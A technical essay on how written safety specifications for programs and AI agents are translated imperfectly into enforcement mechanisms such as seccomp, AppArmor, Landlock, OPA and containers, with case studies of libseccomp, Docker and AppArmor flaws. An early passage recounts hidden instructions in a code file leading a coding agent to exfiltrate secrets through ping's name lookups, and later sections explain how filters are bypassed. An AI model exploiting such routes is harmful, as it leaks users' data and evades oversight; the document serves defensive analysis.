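# Gaps between a written safety specification and the mechanisms that enforce it

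## What it means to enforce a written rule faithfully

A safety specification is a written statement of what a program or an AI agent may and may not do. It can be a line in a design document, a configuration file or a sentence that a user types. It cannot block anything by itself, so it relies on enforcement mechanisms, such as a filter in the operating-system kernel or a policy engine, to allow or block an action when a program attempts it. Each mechanism takes rules in its own form, so the specification must be translated into that form, whether by a compiler, an engineer or a language model. If the translation is wrong, a mechanism can work exactly as designed and still allow something the specification forbids, or block something it allows.

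The gap between the rules people want and the rules a system enforces is older than AI agents. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider remarked that the vocabulary of operating systems is coarse for stating the least access a program needs, and that rules written in it often only approximate what people want. Agents make this problem more serious. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, argues that designers should treat the model inside an agent as an untrusted component. On this view, the rules belong outside the model, at the "action boundary", the interfaces through which the agent reaches files, commands, the network and stored state. There, a reference monitor permits or rejects each action according to a policy. If safety depends on that monitor, it also depends on whether the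 rule the monitor enforces matches the written one.

### A small specification

For example, a specification might let an agent working on a software project read files under /project, write only under /project/out, and contact only one package registry (a server from which developers download libraries).

Most engineers would think this clear, but it leaves open whether changing a file's permission bits counts as a write. To reach the registry, the agent must also look up its address by querying a separate name server, and it is unclear whether that query counts as contact. The second ambiguity has already mattered in practice. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but ran the network diagnostic ping without it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts how instructions hidden in a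 code file could then get secrets out of the machine, because ping looks up a name and the name itself can carry data. Whoever put ping on the list of safe commands presumably didn't think of a name lookup as "sending data".

Suppose the author settles both points by deciding that changing permission bits is a write and that the agent may look up only the registry's name. The specification now classifies every action as permitted or forbidden, and the remaining problems all lie in translating it into a mechanism that enforces it.

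### What each mechanism observes

On Linux, a program opens a file by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel. To create a report, the agent's process might call openat with four arguments: a number standing for a starting directory, a pointer to the text "/project/out/report.txt" in memory, a set of flags (write, create if missing, empty if present), and the permission bits for a new file. The kernel follows the path, finds or creates the file, and returns a file descriptor, a small number that later write calls use in place of the path. Different enforcement mechanisms inspect different points in this sequence.

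Seccomp runs a filter program at the entry to each system call. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter receives the call's number, the raw values of its arguments and some metadata, but it cannot follow a pointer to read data such as a file path. The kernel developers chose this limit because another thread might change the path after the filter checked it and before the kernel used it. The documentation also warns that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for people who build them.

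AppArmor checks access after the kernel has found the file. It uses the kernel's record of the file's location to compute a full path without symbolic links or ".." steps, then compares this path with the profile and denies whatever the profile does not allow. According to AppArmor's technical documentation, the permission belongs to the name. If an administrator renames /etc/shadow and puts a copy in its place, a program with the right to read /etc/shadow can read the new file but loses access to the old one. Network rules in AppArmor 5.0 can specify an address family, an IP address and a port, but not a host name. If the feature set that a profile declares does not match the kernel's, a rule for port 5555 at 127.0.0.1 can become a rule for every IPv4 stream socket.

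Landlock's file rules apply to a directory and everything beneath it. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes separate rights for reading, writing, truncating and creating files. The kernel checks the read and write rights only when a process opens a file, so files that the process opened before it restricted itself stay outside the rules. Landlock's network rules cover TCP and UDP ports but not the hosts at the other end. Landlock cannot yet restrict some actions, including chmod and chown, so it cannot enforce the decision that changing permission bits counts as a write.

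The Open Policy Agent (OPA) documentation describes a decision service. A caller sends structured data, usually JSON, OPA evaluates it against rules in the language Rego, and the caller acts on the answer. OPA does not intercept operations, so its only information about the write is what the caller put in the request. If the caller copies the path as the agent typed it, a string that starts with /project/out and then climbs back up with ".." looks like a path inside the permitted directory, whereas AppArmor would have compared the real location.

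Container isolation changes what names refer to. The container runtime gives a group of processes their own mount namespace, which is a separate file tree, and decides what appears in it. It could mount /project read-only and /project/out on top of it as writable. A file outside the tree has no name inside the container, so no rule has to mention it. A network namespace similarly gives processes their own interfaces and routes.

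| Mechanism | What it has to go on when the agent opens the report for writing | What it has to go on when the agent contacts the registry |
|---|---|---|
| seccomp | Number of the call, a memory address, the flags, the permission bits | Number of the call, a socket number, a memory address, a length |
| AppArmor | Full path after lookup, and the kind of access | Address family, IP address and port, if the kernel and the profile both support this |
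| Landlock | The directories above the file, and the rights needed (create, write, truncate) | Protocol (TCP or UDP) and port |
| OPA | Whatever the caller put in its request | Whatever the caller put in its request |
| Container isolation | The mount on which the path lands, and whether it is read-only | The interfaces and routes inside the namespace |

Combining mechanisms can have unexpected results, because one may change something another relies on. A bind mount shows an existing directory at a second place in the tree, and Landlock rules apply through either path. An overlay file system, however, merges several directories into one view, and Salaün explains that a Landlock rule on one of the underlying directories does not restrict the merged view, or vice versa.

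### A definition

Let *A* be the set of all actions the agent could attempt, and *S* the subset that the specification permits. A mechanism receives only an observation of an action *a*, written *o(a)*, which is one cell of the table above with the details filled in. The mechanism lets through a set *P* of observations, so *a* goes ahead exactly when *o(a)* is in *P*.

- The mechanism is **not too permissive** when every action whose observation lies in *P* is in *S*.
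- The mechanism is **not too strict** when every action in *S* has its observation in *P*.

A mechanism enforces a specification *S* faithfully when it is neither too strict, blocking actions *S* permits, nor too permissive, allowing actions *S* forbids. If the mechanism allows an action *x* exactly when the observation *o(x)* is in a set *P*, then for a given *S*, whether any choice of *P* can achieve this depends only on *o*. Suppose *S* permits an action *a* and forbids an action *b*, and the two produce the same observation. To avoid being too strict, the mechanism must have *o(a)* in *P*. Since *o(b)* equals *o(a)*, the mechanism then also allows *b*, which makes it too permissive. Faithful enforcement is therefore possible only if *S* treats actions with the same observation alike.

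The converse is also true. If no such pair exists, let *P* be the set of observations that permitted actions produce. Then every permitted action passes, and no forbidden action does, because none shares an observation with a permitted one.

When clashing pairs exist, the translator can avoid being too strict or too permissive, but not both. Letting through every observation that some permitted action produces is never too strict, but it admits each forbidden action that looks like a permitted one. Dropping all the ambiguous observations is never too permissive, but it prevents the agent from doing some legitimate work. A compromise that admits some ambiguous observations and drops others is both too strict and too permissive.

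A rule can therefore fail for two reasons. Sometimes *P* is wrong and a better rule exists. In Landlock, for example, truncating a file requires a separate right from writing to it. A translator who implements "may not write" by restricting only the write right leaves the agent able to empty files all over the project. Restricting the truncate right as well fixes this. In other cases *o* is too coarse, and rewriting the rule will not help. The translator then needs a mechanism that observes more, or has to change the environment so that the clashing action can no longer occur.

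The registry clause is mostly of this second kind. Landlock can permit TCP connections to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, but this also permits connections to most other websites. AppArmor with address rules can limit connections to the registry's IP address, but other sites may share that address, as is often the case for services behind a content delivery network.

The definition is limited because it takes *S* as given. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what the user meant, which is a separate and harder problem for agents instructed in ordinary language. The definition also gives no method for proving that a particular *P* is right.

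### Seccomp and the path behind the pointer

The specification permits the agent to open /project/out/report.txt for writing but forbids it to open /project/src/main.py for writing. If the agent tries both with the same flags, the seccomp filter receives the number for openat, the same directory number, and the same flags and permission bits each time, along with a memory address for the path. The filter can't use the address to distinguish the calls, because the address only gives the location of the path text, and a program can put either path at the same location.

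The two calls therefore produce the same observation, so by the argument above no seccomp filter can enforce the write clause. A filter must either block all such writes, which prevents the agent from delivering its report, or allow them all, which lets the agent overwrite the source code. The read clause has the same problem, since a read inside /project looks like a read anywhere else.

The filter can tell reading from writing because the flags are a plain number. But a call can ask to open a file read-only and also truncate it, so a filter that tests only for the write flags would misclassify a destructive call as harmless. With the newer call openat2, the filter can't tell reading from writing at all. The Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* explains that the call takes its flags in a structure behind a pointer, so that later kernels can add fields. The filter sees only the structure's address,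 so it has to allow or block openat2 as a whole, including reads.

Kernel developers have known for years that seccomp filters cannot inspect structures passed by pointer. Edge (2020), in *Seccomp and deep argument inspection*, reported a plan by the kernel developer Kees Cook under which the kernel would copy such structures once and show the copy to the filter. Edge thought the feature might arrive before the end of that year, but it did not. In September 2024 Sarai (2024), a developer at SUSE who designed the scheme of extensible structures, was still presenting a proposal for it, and the current Linux kernel documentation still rules out following pointers. Because filters cannot inspect openat2 calls, they end up withholding a safety feature. Sarai complained that default container profiles are too strict and get in the way of programs that would use openat2, including system tools that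 would use it to keep path lookups inside a chosen directory.

Cook's plan would not have made the write clause enforceable anyway. It concerned the structures that hold flags, and Cook described a "grudging consensus" against inspecting the pointers of every system call, so the path would still not have been inspected.

### Several layers at once

It is sensible to let seccomp allow file writes and leave path checks to a mechanism that observes paths. An action subject to several active layers proceeds only if every layer allows it. Schneider derives the general result that monitors running in tandem enforce the conjunction of their policies. Linux follows this principle. When a process has several seccomp filters, the kernel applies the highest-precedence result, with killing the process ranked highest and allowing the call ranked lowest. A process under Landlock can reach a file only if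 every Landlock layer, the ordinary file permissions and any other security module all grant access.

Rules within a single layer usually combine in the opposite way, by adding permissions. A Landlock layer grants an access if any of its rules along the path grants it, and AppArmor likewise adds up the permissions of all matching rules. Suppose a translator overlooks this difference and puts "read /project" in one Landlock layer and "write /project/out" in a second, and each layer restricts both reading and writing. The first layer blocks every write and the second blocks every read, so the agent can neither read nor write any files. Putting both rules in one layer gives exactly the file access that the specification describes.

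One overly strict layer makes the whole stack too strict, regardless of the other layers, but an overly permissive layer does no harm if another layer catches what it misses. A stack can be faithful only if every forbidden action reaches at least one layer where it produces an observation that no permitted action would produce. That layer can then block the forbidden action without blocking any permitted one.

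Faithful enforcement can fail even when the layers together observe everything the rule depends on. Suppose the specification lets the agent contact a code server on port 22 and a registry on port 443 only. A proxy checks host names, and Landlock checks ports. A connection to the registry on port 22 is forbidden, but it goes through because the proxy allows the host and Landlock allows the port. A stricter rule in either layer would also block permitted connections, so the translator needs one layer that observes host and port together.

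A layer has no effect on actions that never reach it, and these gaps are harder to notice than bad rules. io_uring, a Linux facility introduced in 2019, lets a program place requests in a buffer that it shares with the kernel. Edge relays a warning from the developer Jann Horn that these requests can open files and make network connections without going through the normal system-call entry, where seccomp filters. A filter that blocks openat therefore does not stop a program from opening a file this way. AppArmor and Landlock still apply because they check later, when the kernel handles the file itself. OPA is the extreme case because it evaluates only the actions that callers submit to it. If an agent's file-writing tool queries OPA but its shell tool does not, the policy does not cover files that the agent writes through the shell, however well written the Rego rules are.

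Faithful enforcement also requires what security engineers call complete mediation, which means that every relevant action must pass through the monitor. Schneider's discussion of a rule against sending messages shows how difficult this can be. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and the rule means what its author intended only if the definition of "send" includes them all.

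### What a run-time monitor can enforce

So far the specification has judged actions one at a time. Some rules concern whole runs of a program, and for these there is a limit that no choice of *P* or *o* removes, so long as the mechanism works by watching. Schneider studied mechanisms that observe the steps of a running program and stop it when it is about to break the policy. Such a monitor has no knowledge of what the program will do later or might have done instead. It follows that an enforceable policy must meet three conditions:

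1. It judges each run by itself, without reference to other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it, because the program might stop at any moment.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies of this kind are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Access control is a safety property, and so is the agent's entire specification, where the bad thing is a forbidden read, write or connection. A promise that the agent will eventually get a file it has requested is not a safety property, because however long the agent has waited, the file could still arrive.

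A monitor that works by stopping the program can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. For example, "nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource" is a safety property, but the monitor cannot enforce it because time keeps passing after the program stops. It can enforce the limit if the wait is measured in execution steps instead of seconds.

Enforcing some safety properties also requires memory. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may send no messages after it has read a file. A monitor for this rule needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks all messages in the second. In the terms used above, the history of the run is now part of the action, and a mechanism that doesn't observe that history can't distinguish a harmless message from a forbidden one. A seccomp filter has this limitation because it checks each call by its number and arguments.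 The program can get around the limitation by adding a stricter filter or a new Landlock layer after it reads the file, since both mechanisms let a process tighten its own restrictions while it runs.

A monitor cannot enforce a restriction on information flow exactly. Suppose the agent's specification also said that nothing in the project's files may influence what the registry receives. Whether a request reveals something about a file depends on what the agent would have sent if the file had been different, which is a fact about other runs. A monitor can enforce only a stricter rule that implies the clause, such as Schneider's ban on sending after reading. A stricter rule is always available, even if it has to forbid every run, but stricter rules also block legitimate work. Under Schneider's ban, an agent that has read a single project file can no longer download a package.

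## Seccomp: rules about system-call arguments

A seccomp filter cannot read a file path, but it can read the numbers that a program passes in registers, and many sensible rules concern such numbers. For example, one rule might allow a service to open only internet sockets, and another might allow a container to start threads but not create namespaces. The socket rule failed because a library translated "greater than" incorrectly, which its maintainer could fix. The namespace rule failed because Linux introduced a system call that keeps the relevant number in memory, where the filter cannot read it, and a better compiler would not change that.

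### From a rule to a filter program

Seccomp filters are programs in classic BPF (Berkeley Packet Filter), a small instruction language that Linux also uses to filter network traffic. Most developers avoid writing BPF by hand by using libseccomp, a C library that turns rules into a filter program. A rule names a system call, an action (such as allowing the call, returning an error or killing the process) and, optionally, comparisons between the call's arguments and constants. The seven comparison operators defined in the manual page *seccomp_rule_add(3)* are equal, not equal, less than, less than or equal, greater than, greater than or equal, and "masked equal", which compares only selected bits. A rule matches if all its comparisons hold. A call can have several rules and needs to match only one of them. A default action applies to any call that matches no rule.

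A single rule may compare each argument only once, so it cannot require an argument to be between 2 and 10. To enforce an interval, an author has to write one rule that matches the values below it and another that matches the values above it.

Translating the rules into a filter is harder than it looks because each argument is 64 bits long, but the BPF register used for comparisons holds only 32. The remedy is to test the argument in two halves, as Kerrisk (2026) does in *seccomp/seccomp_arg64.c*. That filter limits lseek, the call that moves the current position in a file, to offsets of at most 1000. It first loads the upper half of the offset and refuses the call if that half is not zero. Otherwise, it compares the lower half with 1000. One of Kerrisk's test values is 0x100000001, or 4,294,967,297. Its lower half is 1, so a filter that skipped the upper half would treat it as an offset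 of 1.

In general, write the argument as *x* = 2³²·*h* + *l* and the constant as *c* = 2³²·*H* + *L*, where *l* and *L* are the lower halves. Equality splits neatly, since *x* = *c* exactly when *h* = *H* and *l* = *L*. Order does not. If *h* is less than *H*, then *x* is at most 2³²·*H* − 1, which is below *c* whatever the lower halves are. If *h* is greater than *H*, *x* is above *c*, again whatever the lower halves are. They matter only when the upper halves tie:

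*x* < *c* exactly when *h* < *H*, or when *h* = *H* and *l* < *L*.

A filter program can follow this rule in order:

1. If *h* < *H*, the comparison holds.
2. If *h* > *H*, it does not hold.
3. Otherwise, it holds exactly when *l* < *L*.

### CVE-2019-9893

Before version 2.4.0, libseccomp left out step 2. Jann Horn of Google found and reported the fault. The report, archived on Exploit-DB, includes a demonstration and a listing of the generated filter. For a "less than" rule, the filter checked whether *h* < *H* and, if not, went straight to comparing the lower halves. The comparison therefore held whenever *h* < *H* or *l* < *L*.

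| Argument | Constant | Upper halves | Lower halves | Is the argument less than the constant? | Result of the faulty test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 0x100000000 | 5 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 5 | No | Yes |
| 0x100000009 | 5 | 1 and 0 | 9 and 5 | No | No |
| 9 | 0x100000005 | 0 and 1 | 9 and 5 | Yes | Yes |

By this test, 4,294,967,296 is less than 5. A correct filter for "less than 5" matches five numbers, but the faulty one matched every 64-bit number whose lower half is below 5, about 21 billion in all. Replacing "or" with "and" would not have fixed it. The test "*h* ≤ *H* and *l* < *L*" gives the wrong answer in the last row, because 9 is less than 0x100000005 although its lower half is not less than 5. The fault affected only the four ordering operators because testing the two halves independently works for equality but not for ordering.

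The fault could make a filter too strict or too permissive, depending on the rule's action. Horn demonstrated this with mincore, a call that reports which pages of memory are loaded. The rule blocked the call for addresses below 0x123456789abc, and the default allowed it for all others. Horn tried ten addresses and got two wrong results. The filter blocked 0x123500000000 and 0x123600000000, although both are above the limit. If the rule had allowed low addresses and the default had blocked the rest, the filter would have wrongly allowed these two.

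Horn searched Debian's source code for programs that used ordering comparisons in this way and found two, systemd and Tor. In systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux distributions, an administrator can write a line that limits a service to IPv4 and IPv6 sockets, which are socket families 2 and 10. systemd translated the line into rules that refused any number below 2, any number above 10, and the unlisted numbers in between. The filter should have refused a request for family 0x100000003, because that number is far above 10. But the faulty program compared only the lower half of the number, 3, with 10, and let the request through. The kernel ignores the upper half of this argument, so it handled the request as one for family 3, an amateur-radio protocol.

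Requests for families 3 to 9 therefore passed the running filter when a bit was set in the upper half, although the written line forbade all seven. Horn at first believed that a second systemd filter would catch such requests, but then realised that it covered only programs with an unusual calling convention. In a test on Debian 10, the filter refused an ordinary request for family 3, but the same request with the extra bit set reached the kernel's networking code.

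Tor, the anonymity software, used ordering comparisons to protect a region of its memory. Its filter allowed mprotect, which changes access rights to memory, to make addresses readable and writable if they lay below or above the region. According to a comment in Tor's code, the rule has two parts because of how libseccomp handles intervals. The consequences for Tor were probably small. If the library compiled the "below" rule the same way as Horn's, it would have allowed a protected address only where the region crossed a multiple of 2³², which a small region rarely does.

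The library's maintainer announced the problem and the corrected version 2.4.0 on 14 March 2019. In *libseccomp*, Moore (2019) knew of no workaround and decided not to add the fix to the 2.3 series because the change was complex and risky. Moore also added a regression test, *49-sim-64b_comparisons* (2019), which runs Horn's addresses through a simulated filter. The test reverses the rule so that only low addresses pass, and 0x123500000000 must now result in a kill.

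Estimates of the severity varied widely. Ubuntu's *CVE-2019-9893* (2019) lists a score of 9.8 out of 10, "critical". Arunesh (2019) opened Red Hat's tracking entry, *CVE-2019-9893 libseccomp*. Red Hat engineer Riccardo Schirone raised the rating to "important" because of systemd, then lowered it to "moderate" four days later, reasoning that an attacker would first have to take over a program and then find a use for the loose filter. The lower rating seems the better judgement of the immediate danger, though a filter is meant to protect the system when someone has already taken over the program.

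A correct filter was possible all along. The kernel gave the filter all 64 bits, systemd's rules expressed what the administrator wanted, and the manual defined "greater than" in the usual way. Only the compiler's translation was wrong, and systemd needed no new rules once the library was fixed. The library's Go interface had a similar fault. According to Tenable's *CVE-2017-18367*, versions up to 0.9.0 joined the comparisons in a rule with "or" instead of "and", so a call that met one of several conditions passed as if it had met them all. Regression tests catch such a fault only once someone has thought of the right values to test, whereas the research compiler Jitk comes with a proof of correctness.

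Even with a correct compiler, a rule can fail to match the argument its author intended. If a C program supplies the constant −1 as a 32-bit number, the compiler may widen it to 64 bits by filling the upper half with ones, while the system-call argument may have zeros there. For this reason, libseccomp recommends macros that state the width explicitly.

### "No new namespaces" in Docker's default profile

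Docker has a default seccomp profile for containers whose users do not choose another, but a profile has no effect unless the runtime attaches it. Docker's documentation describes the default as an allowlist, which returns an error for any call it does not permit. It blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls, including the io_uring calls. One of its aims is to stop containers from creating new namespaces, because container isolation depends on them. The kernel already requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a broad administrator privilege, to create any namespace except a user namespace. An unprivileged process can often create a user namespace and hold privileges inside it that it lacks outside, so the seccomp rule is the main restriction on creating them.

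The profile can block every call to unshare, which moves a process into new namespaces, but it can't do the same with clone because programs also use clone to start ordinary processes and threads. The rule for clone instead checks the call's flags, a number in which each bit requests a feature. Seven of the bits request new namespaces, and together they make the number 0x7e020000, which appears in decimal as 2114060288 in a copy of the profile on Rust Digger. The rule permits clone if none of these seven bits is set.

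An ordinary request for a child process might have the flags 0x11, which only specify the signal that the parent receives when the child exits. None of the seven bits is set, so the filter allows the call. A request that also asks for a user namespace has the flags 0x10000011. Masking leaves 0x10000000 instead of zero, so the rule does not match and the filter returns the default error. CVE-2019-9893 did not affect this rule because the filter can test a masked equality one half of the argument at a time.

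The rule needs upkeep. A discussion on Docker's forum, *Seccomp profile*, concerns an older version of the number, 0x7c020000, which lacks the bit for the namespace that hides the kernel's hierarchy of resource limits. The profile also has to treat IBM's s390 machines separately, because their flags arrive in the second argument. But on each machine the filter receives the information it needs to enforce the intended restriction.

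In 2019 Linux gained clone3, a newer version of clone with room for more options. CS50's copy of the manual page, *clone, __clone2, clone3*, shows that clone3, like openat2, takes its flags in a structure behind a pointer. The filter cannot read that structure, so it cannot reliably distinguish a permitted request for a thread from a forbidden request for a user namespace. Berrangé (2021), in *seccomp*, concluded that Docker could not reproduce the clone rule for clone3. Allowing clone3 would have let containers bypass the namespace rule, so the profile had to refuse it to any container without CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

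A seccomp filter cannot read the memory a pointer refers to, but it can pass the call to a supervising process that can. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the supervisor must copy the arguments before judging them, because the originals may change. This works for a call such as mount, which a container manager can carry out itself from the copy. But it is hard to see how a supervisor could start a thread inside another process. If it tells the kernel to proceed with the original call instead, the kernel rereads the structure, and the flags may have changed.

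### How the error code became part of the rule

When a filter refuses a call with an error, the filter's author chooses the error number, and the program receives it as if the kernel had produced it. The two numbers that mattered for clone3 were EPERM (1), which means that the operation is not permitted, and ENOSYS (38), which means that the kernel has no such call.

By the summer of 2021, developers had changed glibc, the C library that most Linux programs depend on, to try clone3 first when starting a thread. If clone3 returned ENOSYS, glibc tried clone instead, and it treated any other error as final. The fallback was meant for older kernels, but it also worked well in containers. The filter could read clone's flags, so threads started and requests for new namespaces failed. If the filter returned EPERM for clone3, glibc gave up and the program could not start any threads.

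The filter blocks clone3 with either error code, so a definition based only on which calls pass would treat the two versions as the same, even though they differ in what the program can do afterwards. Nobody at Docker meant to forbid threads, but a profile with the wrong error code prevented programs from creating them. Returning ENOSYS comes closer to the intention, but clone3 can also choose the new process's ID or place the process directly in a particular control group, and clone can do neither.

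The failures appeared on widely used build services. FreeIPA's *[azure] clone3 and glibc 2.34 in container* records that clone3 failed with EPERM in Docker containers on Azure, where developers were working on FreeIPA, an identity-management system. In July 2021, Weimer, in *RFC*, asked other glibc developers whether to remove clone3 from the coming release, and got one failing GitHub job to run again by adding a single option that turned off seccomp for the container. This is a common problem with overly strict rules. The profile blocked a harmless call, and the quickest fix also removed all its other restrictions.

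### What runc changed

The wrong error code came from a default in runc, the program that Docker uses to start containers. The filters it built returned EPERM for every call that the profile did not permit. In a discussion titled *seccomp filter should return ENOSYS for unknown syscalls*, runc's developers worked out that this code covered two situations. Either the profile's author had considered a call and rejected it, or the call did not exist when the author wrote the profile. ENOSYS is reasonable in the second situation, because the container then behaves as if it ran on an older kernel. One participant suggested listing only forbidden calls, even though new ones would then pass unchecked, but others wanted to keep the allowlist and change only the error code.

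The matter became urgent because of faccessat2, a new system call that checks whether a program may access a file. A real check can return EPERM. If a filter also returns EPERM because it does not recognise the call, the program can't distinguish that error from the result of a real check.

In January 2021 Sarai, whose GitHub name is cyphar, changed runc. In *seccomp*, cyphar (2021) explained that neither the profile format nor libseccomp could express "calls newer than this profile", so runc had to estimate which calls were newer. Linux numbers its system calls roughly in order of arrival, so runc now finds the highest-numbered call that the profile mentions and adds about ten instructions to the front of the filter to return ENOSYS for anything higher. Lower-numbered calls missing from the profile still get EPERM, on the assumption that the profile's author left them out deliberately. runc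 adds these instructions only to profiles that block by default.

The weakness of this guess is that a rule about one call can change the result for another. On ordinary 64-bit PCs, clone3 is call number 435. If the highest-numbered call in a profile is 434, clone3 returns ENOSYS and threads work. If someone then permits the harmless call epoll_pwait2, number 441, clone3 is no longer above the highest number in the profile, so it returns EPERM. Threads then fail, even though the edit only permitted another call and changed no rule about threads.

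Weimer suspected that this had happened. In the same month as the runc change, Sarai had written an update to Docker's profile that added epoll_pwait2 and another call numbered above 435. The boundary would have moved only on machines whose libseccomp was new enough to include these names, which might explain why the fault appeared on some services and not on Weimer's own system. Berrangé complained that runc's behaviour was very hard to reason about, and was less sure of Weimer's explanation because Docker's latest profile had unexpectedly worked in a test.

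Before Sarai merged the runc change, a reviewer had asked about this possibility, and Sarai had accepted it as a hazard for profile authors. In the glibc thread, Szabolcs Nagy, a developer at Arm, called the design broken and argued that a filter should return ENOSYS unless a profile explicitly asks for something else. Sarai agreed that this would have been the right design from the start, but existing profiles relied on EPERM for calls such as clone and unshare, where programs should not mistake a refusal for a sign that the kernel is too old to support the call. In the longer term, Sarai planned for each profile to state the kernel version its author wrote it for.

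Without waiting for that, Berrangé added an explicit rule to Docker that returns ENOSYS for clone3, so the result no longer depends on the boundary. Moby's *Merge pull request #42681 from berrange/seccomp-clone3* shows the full rule, which returns error number 38 (ENOSYS) and makes an exception for containers with CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Developers of Flatpak, which runs desktop applications in sandboxes, reached the same conclusion. In *run*, McVittie prepared Flatpak's filters to return ENOSYS for new calls but kept EPERM for the calls they already blocked.

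EPERM is still the general default. The discussion *Incorrect default errnoRet ?* gives compatibility with older configurations as the reason, and Docker's *profiles/seccomp/default.json* now sets the error number explicitly.

### A socket rule that seccomp could not carry

Specifying the error code let programs create threads again, but the filter still could not read the flags, and Docker met the same limit in 2026. On 29 April researchers disclosed "Copy Fail", a flaw in the Linux kernel's cryptographic interface that could let a program in a container change what other processes on the machine read from files. Programs reach this interface through a socket family named AF_ALG. Docker (2026) reports that version 29.4.2 of Docker Engine blocked the family in the profile's rule for socket, which takes the family number as an ordinary argument that the filter can read. However, 32-bit programs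 can also open sockets through an older call, socketcall, which takes a pointer to its real arguments. The filter could not detect AF_ALG there, so Docker blocked socketcall entirely.

That broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including some games. The remedy for clone3 was no use here, because it relied on glibc falling back from clone3 to an older call. socketcall is itself the older call, and the programs that depended on it, such as those built with older 32-bit versions of glibc or with Go for 32-bit PCs, did not fall back to socket. Cormack had already withdrawn an earlier set of Docker's socket rules, in *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"*, because socketcall made them ineffective.

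In version 29.4.3 Docker allowed socketcall again and left the decision to the Linux security modules AppArmor and SELinux. Both check when the kernel creates the socket, after it has read the family number from memory, so it no longer matters which call the program used. They can refuse AF_ALG without affecting other 32-bit networking. Docker kept the seccomp rule for socket as a second check, but on a host where neither module is active, a program can still use socketcall to create an AF_ALG socket. Docker's documentation of the default profile still lists socketcall as denied, so an administrator who relied on it would expect a restriction that the filter no longer applies.

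## AppArmor: a mount rule that the compiler widened

AppArmor can distinguish requests that look identical to seccomp, but a compiler has to translate its rules. For about a decade, that compiler produced looser restrictions than some of the rules specified. The fault, CVE-2016-1585, affected rules about mounting, which attaches a file system to the directory tree. GCVE's *AppArmor mount rules grant excessive permissions* (2019) classifies it as "Improper translation of access control rules to policy".

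Mount rules matter to AppArmor because it assigns file permissions by path. A program that is allowed to mount can make a file appear at a second path, which the profile's file rules may not cover. Bumiller (2018), in *apparmor*, gave this as the reason to restrict writable bind mounts in the profiles of LXC, a container manager.

### From profile text to automaton

An administrator writes a profile as text, and apparmor_parser compiles it into a finite automaton, a table of states and transitions that the kernel loads. When a confined program tries to mount something, the kernel encodes the attempt as a string of bytes and runs it through the automaton one byte at a time. The final state determines whether the mount is allowed. The kernel uses only this table, so if the parser makes a mistake, nothing later checks the table against the profile's text.

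According to AppArmor's *Encoding of Path information for Mount rules*, the string begins with the byte 07, which marks a mount rule, followed immediately by the mount point. The parser's source code shows that the source, file-system type and flags come next, with a zero byte between fields, and sometimes a field for options specific to one file system. The kernel stores the flags as bits of a number, and the parser writes one byte for each bit that is set. The flag make-slave becomes the byte 0x14. The option rw (read-write) adds no byte, because the kernel marks a read-write mount by leaving the read-only bit clear. An ordinary read-write mount can therefore have an empty flag field.

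A small error in this encoding changes what a rule means. *Fix the mount flags set generated by the parser* (Johansen, 2012) corrected an early case, in which a rule for recursive bind mounts compiled into a pattern that contained the byte for "bind" but not the one for "recursive". The parser had failed to reset a length counter between flags. Until December 2014, the parser also accepted nonexistent mount options, such as XXX, and reported success (Johansen, 2023, commit log).

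Mounting is harder to encode than opening a file because one system call does several jobs. Depending on the flags, it attaches a new file system, makes a directory appear at a second place, moves a mount, changes a mount's options, or changes how a mount shares events with its copies. A comment in AppArmor's source code describes the mount command's options and flags as "a mess". According to the same comment, a rule permits only mounts that match its stated conditions, and any condition left out matches every value. A bare "mount" rule therefore covers all five jobs and needs a pattern for each, whereas a rule that names make-slave needs only one.

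### One rule becomes two

On 28 June 2016 John Johansen, AppArmor's lead developer, reported a problem with this rule:

```
mount options=(rw,make-slave) -> **,
```

It lets a program turn any existing mount into a "slave", which receives later mounts and unmounts from the mount it was copied from but passes none back. It should not let the program attach anything new. But Johansen, in *mount rules grant excessive permissions*, found that a program under this rule could also mount proc, the file system through which Linux exposes processes and kernel settings. The parser had compiled the line as if the author had written two rules:

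```
mount options=(rw,make-slave) -> **,
mount options=rw,
```

The second rule permits ordinary read-write mounts. Johansen traced it to parser code shared by rules with and without flags. A rule without flags may need several patterns, but a rule with flags should produce only the pattern that matches those flags.

The second rule may have lost its flag through the same kind of fault that Wilson (2015) had described nine months earlier, in *Mount flag handling*, for "remount, bind" rules. In that case, the parser generated the intended rule and another that allowed all bind mounts, because it masked out flags that did not belong to the operation it was encoding. If the parser encoded the make-slave rule as an ordinary mount, masking would remove make-slave. The rw option adds no byte, so the flag field would be empty, as in an ordinary read-write mount.

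Wilson objected that the enforced rules could end up "silently different from the rules specified by the user", and suggested that the parser reject impossible combinations or at least warn about them. In *Mount flag handling*, Johansen (2015) agreed that an error or warning would be better. He defended the masking as deliberately strict, arguing that a rule is easier to loosen later than to tighten. However, the masking had loosened the rules, and it took years to tighten them.

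In the first section's terms, the error was in *P*. There was no problem with *o*, because the kernel supplies the flags that let the automaton distinguish a make-slave request from an ordinary mount. As with libseccomp's comparisons, the author's rule was correct and only the compiler needed to change.

### Why the fault lasted

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | AppArmor gains mount rules, around version 2.8 |
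| 28 June 2016 | Johansen reports the fault publicly |
| 22 April 2019 | The CVE record appears |
| March 2023 | Developers merge the main repair, which goes into versions 3.1.4, 3.0.10 and 2.13.8 |
| By 22 June 2023 | Versions 3.1.5, 3.0.11 and 2.13.9 fix a regression, and 3.1.6, 3.0.12 and 2.13.10 fix another |
| 25 September 2024 | Ubuntu announces the fix for 20.04 and 22.04 |

For years the difference would have affected few systems. By July 2017 Johansen had an unfinished patch, but other work took priority. openSUSE had just closed its copy of the bug report because its kernel did not support mount rules.

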